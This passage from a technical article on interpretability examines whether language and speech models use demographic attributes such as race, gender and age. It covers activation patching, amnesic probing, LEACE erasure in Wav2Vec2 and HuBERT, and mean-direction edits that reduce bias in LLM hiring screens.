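Here p̂_A is the model's prediction for group A, p_B is how group B actually answered, and p̂_new is the prediction after an intervention that should turn A into B. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt produced an average shift of only 0.004, while the model's total error was about 0.37. In one example, the actual answers of two age groups differed by 11 points, but changing the age in the prompt moved the prediction by 1.7.

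The third test was activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Copying only head 16 of layer 11 never reliably shifted answers toward the target group. For race with religion, it moved answers away from the target group more than copying a random head did, in all 12 pairs of groups. Copying all 32 heads of the layer worked better, most clearly for race with political ideology, where the shift was 42% as large as the one from replacing the whole identity (p = 0.002). Only this result, out of 12 tests at fixed layers, remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The effect may come from ideology, since the patch can change both attributes.

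Head 16 doesn't carry the dependence on its own, although its activations match public opinion across all six types, which would make it an obvious choice for a "demographic head". A type's fidelity also didn't predict how strongly patching affected it. For education with income, one of the most faithful types, patching any single layer had no reliable effect. The model could still be using copies of this information spread over several layers, which patching one layer at a time would miss.

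An ablation experiment on this model would have had little chance of showing an effect. If replacing a person's entire identity in the prompt barely changes the answer, ablating a few race neurons can't reduce the difference between groups by much. It makes sense to change the attribute in the input first and measure how much effect there is to explain.

Robbani's probes predict survey answers, not a person's race, so calling race "readable" here needs some care. A linear probe on head 16 came 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model did. But the probe had mostly learned how people in general answer. Averaging other groups' answers to the same question came even closer, and the probe was almost useless at ranking the groups on a given question.

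### Erase the attribute, then check the output

Testing whether a network needs an attribute requires removing the attribute itself, not just some neurons that respond to it. Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing for this. They run INLP until a new linear probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the edited activations through the rest of the network and compare the damage with that from the random control.

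In BERT, a linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing. After Elazar and colleagues erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so this part of the network wasn't using it to predict words. Across the six linguistic properties in the study, the probe's accuracy was not significantly related to how much erasure harmed word prediction.

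The result can change with the task. In those tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, erasing the same kind of information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The difference is small, but it is in the opposite direction from the earlier tests.

Erasing an attribute may remove other information too, so amnesic probing includes another control, which gives the erased labels back to the network as extra numbers and retrains only the step that predicts words. For parts of speech, this raised accuracy to 97.3%, above its level before the erasure, though retraining without the erasure also gained three to four points. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed much other information.

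Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, used a similar approach to test whether speech recognition needs a speaker's gender. They used LEACE to erase gender before every layer of two models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, working from the first layer to the last. The table gives the models' word error rates, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words:

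| Model and recordings | Before | After erasing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, audiobooks | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| Wav2Vec2, short sentences | 23.96 | 24.18 |
| HuBERT, audiobooks | 2.07 | 2.90 |
| HuBERT, short sentences | 19.23 | 21.57 |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which is fair for Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more mistakes on audiobooks. Erasing random directions for comparison would show whether the increase came from losing gender information or from editing the model in general.

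Even the Wav2Vec2 result doesn't show that the whole network doesn't need gender. After erasure, a linear probe performed near chance on the input to each layer, but it could read gender almost perfectly from the output of the early layers. The erasure had left nonlinear information about gender, which those layers made linearly readable again. An early layer could therefore have used gender before the next erasure. Only the last two layers didn't recover it, so the evidence that gender is unnecessary is strongest there.

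When Krishnan and colleagues probed those layers at separate moments of each recording, they found information about gender mainly in the first and last frames, which often contain silence. They found almost none in the middle, where the words are. This may explain why removing gender information from those layers did so little harm.

### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited directions for race and gender in models that screened job applicants. They gave the models identical CVs with different names and told them not to discriminate. This worked with simple prompts. But when the prompt also described a real company's culture or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women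 over men.

Their edit starts from the difference between two groups' average activations, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scales the result to length 1. Call this direction u. At every layer, the edit then moves each activation vector v to the same position along u:

$$v'=v+(b-v\cdot u)\,u$$

The target b is halfway between the two groups' average positions. Setting the position to zero instead of b left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

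The edit usually reduced the difference in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, even though the directions came from simple synthetic examples rather than real CVs. The edit also worked when the CV had no name but mentioned membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% in Gemma-3.

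Interview rates can only show that demographic attributes have stopped affecting the decision, although Karvonen and Marks present this approach as removing a model's ability to represent them. The edit can also leave a difference between the group means, because dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the mean difference unless the coordinates that differ between the groups all vary equally. For example, if two coordinates both have a gap of 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, then u is (2, 1)/√5 and the edit leaves gaps of −0.2 and 0.4. By the equal-means theorem, a refitted linear probe can then still beat a constant guess at that layer.

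### Is it enough to change the behaviour?

A leftover signal may not matter to someone who wants fair hiring decisions. Biased decisions harm applicants, but if the edited model makes fair ones, a probe's ability to read gender or race from it does not seem to give applicants grounds for complaint. Removing the signal can also do harm. Shan and Mueller warn that it could stop a model from recognising minority names in translation or search, where recognising them is part of the task.

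The argument for removal is that somebody may later use the model differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give the example of a search system that matches CVs to job openings by comparing their embeddings. This system uses the activations directly, so fixing the model's written answers doesn't protect it. New classifiers can also use information that remains after removal. After LEACE had reduced the gender gap in predicting professions from biographies, retraining the classifier brought much of the gap back.

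Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to predict occupations, gender became much harder to read, especially in the final layers. They suspect that the remaining bias is mostly in the classifier on top. But these models hadn't been debiased first, so the experiment doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect information that remains after an ablation.

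The hiring experiments also show the risk of testing only a model's behaviour. The models looked fair until the prompts became more realistic, and such tests cover only the situations their designers thought to include. If the attribute is still readable, the model may use it again when given a new prompt.

The right test therefore depends on how the activations will be used. An employer who keeps the model fixed and tests it on realistic applications can reasonably judge it by its decisions. A company that gives embeddings to customers, who will train their own classifiers, can't know what those classifiers will pick up. It needs refitted probes, including nonlinear ones, because its customers may train nonlinear classifiers.
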